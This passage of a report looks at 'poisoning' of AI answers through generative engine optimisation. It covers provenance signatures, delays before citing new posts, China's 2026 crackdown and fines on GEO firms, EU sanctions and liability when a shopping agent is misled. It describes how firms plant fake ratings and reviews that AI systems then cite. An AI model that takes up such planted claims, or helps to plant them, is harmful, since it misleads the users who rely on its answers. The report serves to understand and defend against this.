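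Liu and colleagues therefore want defenders to check who published a cited page, how they published it, and how soon afterwards an AI system cited it. An AI company could have its system wait a day or two before citing new posts on open platforms, which would give moderators time to act. The delay would slow the system's answers about breaking news, when a forum may have the only eyewitness accounts.

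### Signed provenance records

A signed provenance record lets software check who published a page. The publisher's software turns the text into a short number called a hash and signs it with a private key, a secret code that only the publisher holds. An agent that fetches the page recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed a word, the hashes won't match. A forger can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

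Such records affect adoption by giving an agent better grounds for accepting or rejecting what it reads. An agent that looked for Le Point's signature could have doubted the fake video that imitated the magazine. An agent could also recognise that three reviews came from one publisher and count them once. But somebody has to vouch that a key belongs to Le Point, which again gives some power to a few organisations. Small publishers that never set up a key might also look suspicious.

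A valid signature lets an agent confirm who published a document and that nobody has altered it since, but the document's claims can still be false. The earphone maker can sign its fake laboratory test with its own key, and the signature will pass the agent's check.

The record also doesn't necessarily show who paid for a page. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, an advertising firm built the site with money from the Israeli government. The site could have signed every report under the fake think tank's name without mentioning the government.

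### China's campaign against GEO

China acted fastest, after the television programme about the invented fitness tracker in March 2026. In April its Ministry of State Security warned that false reviews and product descriptions could become an AI system's "standard answer", according to Huanqiu's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*. On 30 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. Xinhua's English summary doesn't mention GEO, but *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, an English version of a fuller account, says the targets include malicious marketing through GEO and the sale of tools and lessons for it.

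The regulator also criticised AI services that don't cross-check the sources they cite, warn users of risks or provide links. This is one of the few official measures that address adoption. However, cross-checking can fail when several planted pages agree with one another, a weakness that Chen and colleagues measured.

Two local market regulators have fined GEO firms 50,000 yuan each, or about $7,000. In Beijing, inspectors visited the firm Baifu in May and found six award plaques on its office wall. Baifu had bought the plaques for 2,400 yuan in total, and Yang (2026), in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*, reports that the organisations named on them were not legally registered. Baifu had also claimed an overall score of 99.6, a market share of 49% and a renewal rate of 99%. It had adapted these numbers from competitors' advertising and spread them across several platforms to improve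 its position in AI answers. The company accepted the penalty and apologised, but said that no client had been harmed.

The regulator thus punished Baifu for lying about itself, not for planting false claims on behalf of clients. A Shenzhen case that became public in October more closely resembles the trade shown on television. A small firm tested AI models to learn what they tended to cite, then invented industry ratings and posted them on social platforms. The regulator treated this as false advertising under China's law against unfair competition, according to IT Home's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026).

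The fines are probably too small to deter a successful firm. A seller with 200 clients would take in $56,000 a year, eight times the fine, even if each client paid the lowest price that Liu and colleagues found. If regulators caught one in ten such sellers each year, the expected penalty would be $700 a year. The publicity may hurt a GEO firm more than the fine, since the firm sells its clients a good reputation.

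Early evidence on the campaign is discouraging. In June, the Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the business had never gone away and that the television exposé had made more people aware of it. Firms that used to promise to influence AI answers now offered "source management" and more accurate brand recognition. These findings came less than two months into the campaign, so they can't show its final effect. But the Shenzhen case suggests that in the autumn at least some firms were still trying to influence AI answers, or that regulators were still dealing with older conduct.

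The industry has also written rules for itself. *影响AI答案的红线在哪？* (Fan, 2026) reports that more than 40 organisations launched an initiative for responsible GEO in April, and that a guide in June sorted nine kinds of risky conduct by severity. People who work in GEO helped write the guide. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) reports that by October China had voluntary standards for how firms measure results, set prices, write contracts and avoid manipulation. Voluntary rules help honest clients choose a supplier, but sellers who profit from fake reviews can ignore them.

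### Europe's sanctions on Russian outlets

Since 2022, EU sanctions have banned the broadcasting of RT and several other Russian outlets and forbidden companies to help distribute their content. Lawmakers wrote the ban with broadcasters, internet providers and online platforms in mind, and it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot that summarises an RT article in its own words. Several chatbots did this when Reporters Without Borders asked them to in the summer of 2026.

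A strict reading would reduce exposure to the sanctioned sites, but the same claims could still arrive through the Pravda network or another site that copies them. It could also hinder legitimate work, for example by a journalist who needs an accurate summary of what RT said about an attack.

### Who is liable when an agent is misled

In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026) of Nankai University's competition law centre set out how Chinese law might divide responsibility. If an agent buys bad earphones because of a fake test, four parties besides the shopper may share the blame.

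| Party | When it may be liable |
|---|---|
| The client, such as the earphone maker | It ordered the false claims, or knew about them and let them go ahead |
| The GEO firm | It invented the claims, or helped to spread them knowing they were false |
| The website that hosts the page | It failed in its legal duty to deal with illegal content |
| The AI company | It failed in a legal duty over something it could control, depending on its fault and the harm |

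Chen Bing and Zhu would normally hold the client mainly responsible. In their view, an AI company is not fully liable for everything its system cites, but it cannot escape liability by calling its technology neutral. They consider ordinary GEO legal, so a business may publish true, checkable information as often as it likes. The harder cases involve true statements that someone has selected and repeated until an AI system draws a one-sided conclusion.

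A regulator can prove false advertising without showing that an AI system cited the claim or that any customer believed it. Proving that a firm disrupted an AI service requires more evidence, because an AI system that cites a false page may still be working normally in the legal sense. The system's answers to the same question also vary, so Chen Bing and Zhu want repeated tests over time, along with records of what the firm published.

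A shopper who wants her money back faces a harder task than the regulator, because she has to connect her own loss to a particular page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* points out that a user can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the page, the retrieval or the model. The page may also have changed since her agent read it, and she may not know who wrote it. Few people would go to that trouble over a pair of earphones. An investor whose agent sold shares because of a false report would have a stronger reason to sue, but the defendant might be abroad or she might not be able to identify one.

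An agent that pays by itself also raises the question of whether the shopper agreed to the purchase. If the agent asked her first, the AI company can argue that she made the choice, even though she relied on the agent's account of the evidence. If it didn't ask, the company may have to show that her original request covered the purchase. A confirmation step therefore protects both the shopper and the company, but it may protect the company more if she approves whatever the agent suggests.

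Records would make these disputes easier to settle. Chen Bing and Zhu want GEO firms to log what they published, where and when, and platforms and AI companies to keep records of sources and of how they dealt with illegal content. They also argue that deleting the original page is not enough, because copies can keep spreading the claim. They say a firm that a regulator has punished should ask other sites to correct or remove their copies, and the regulator should check the AI answers repeatedly before concluding that the correction has worked.
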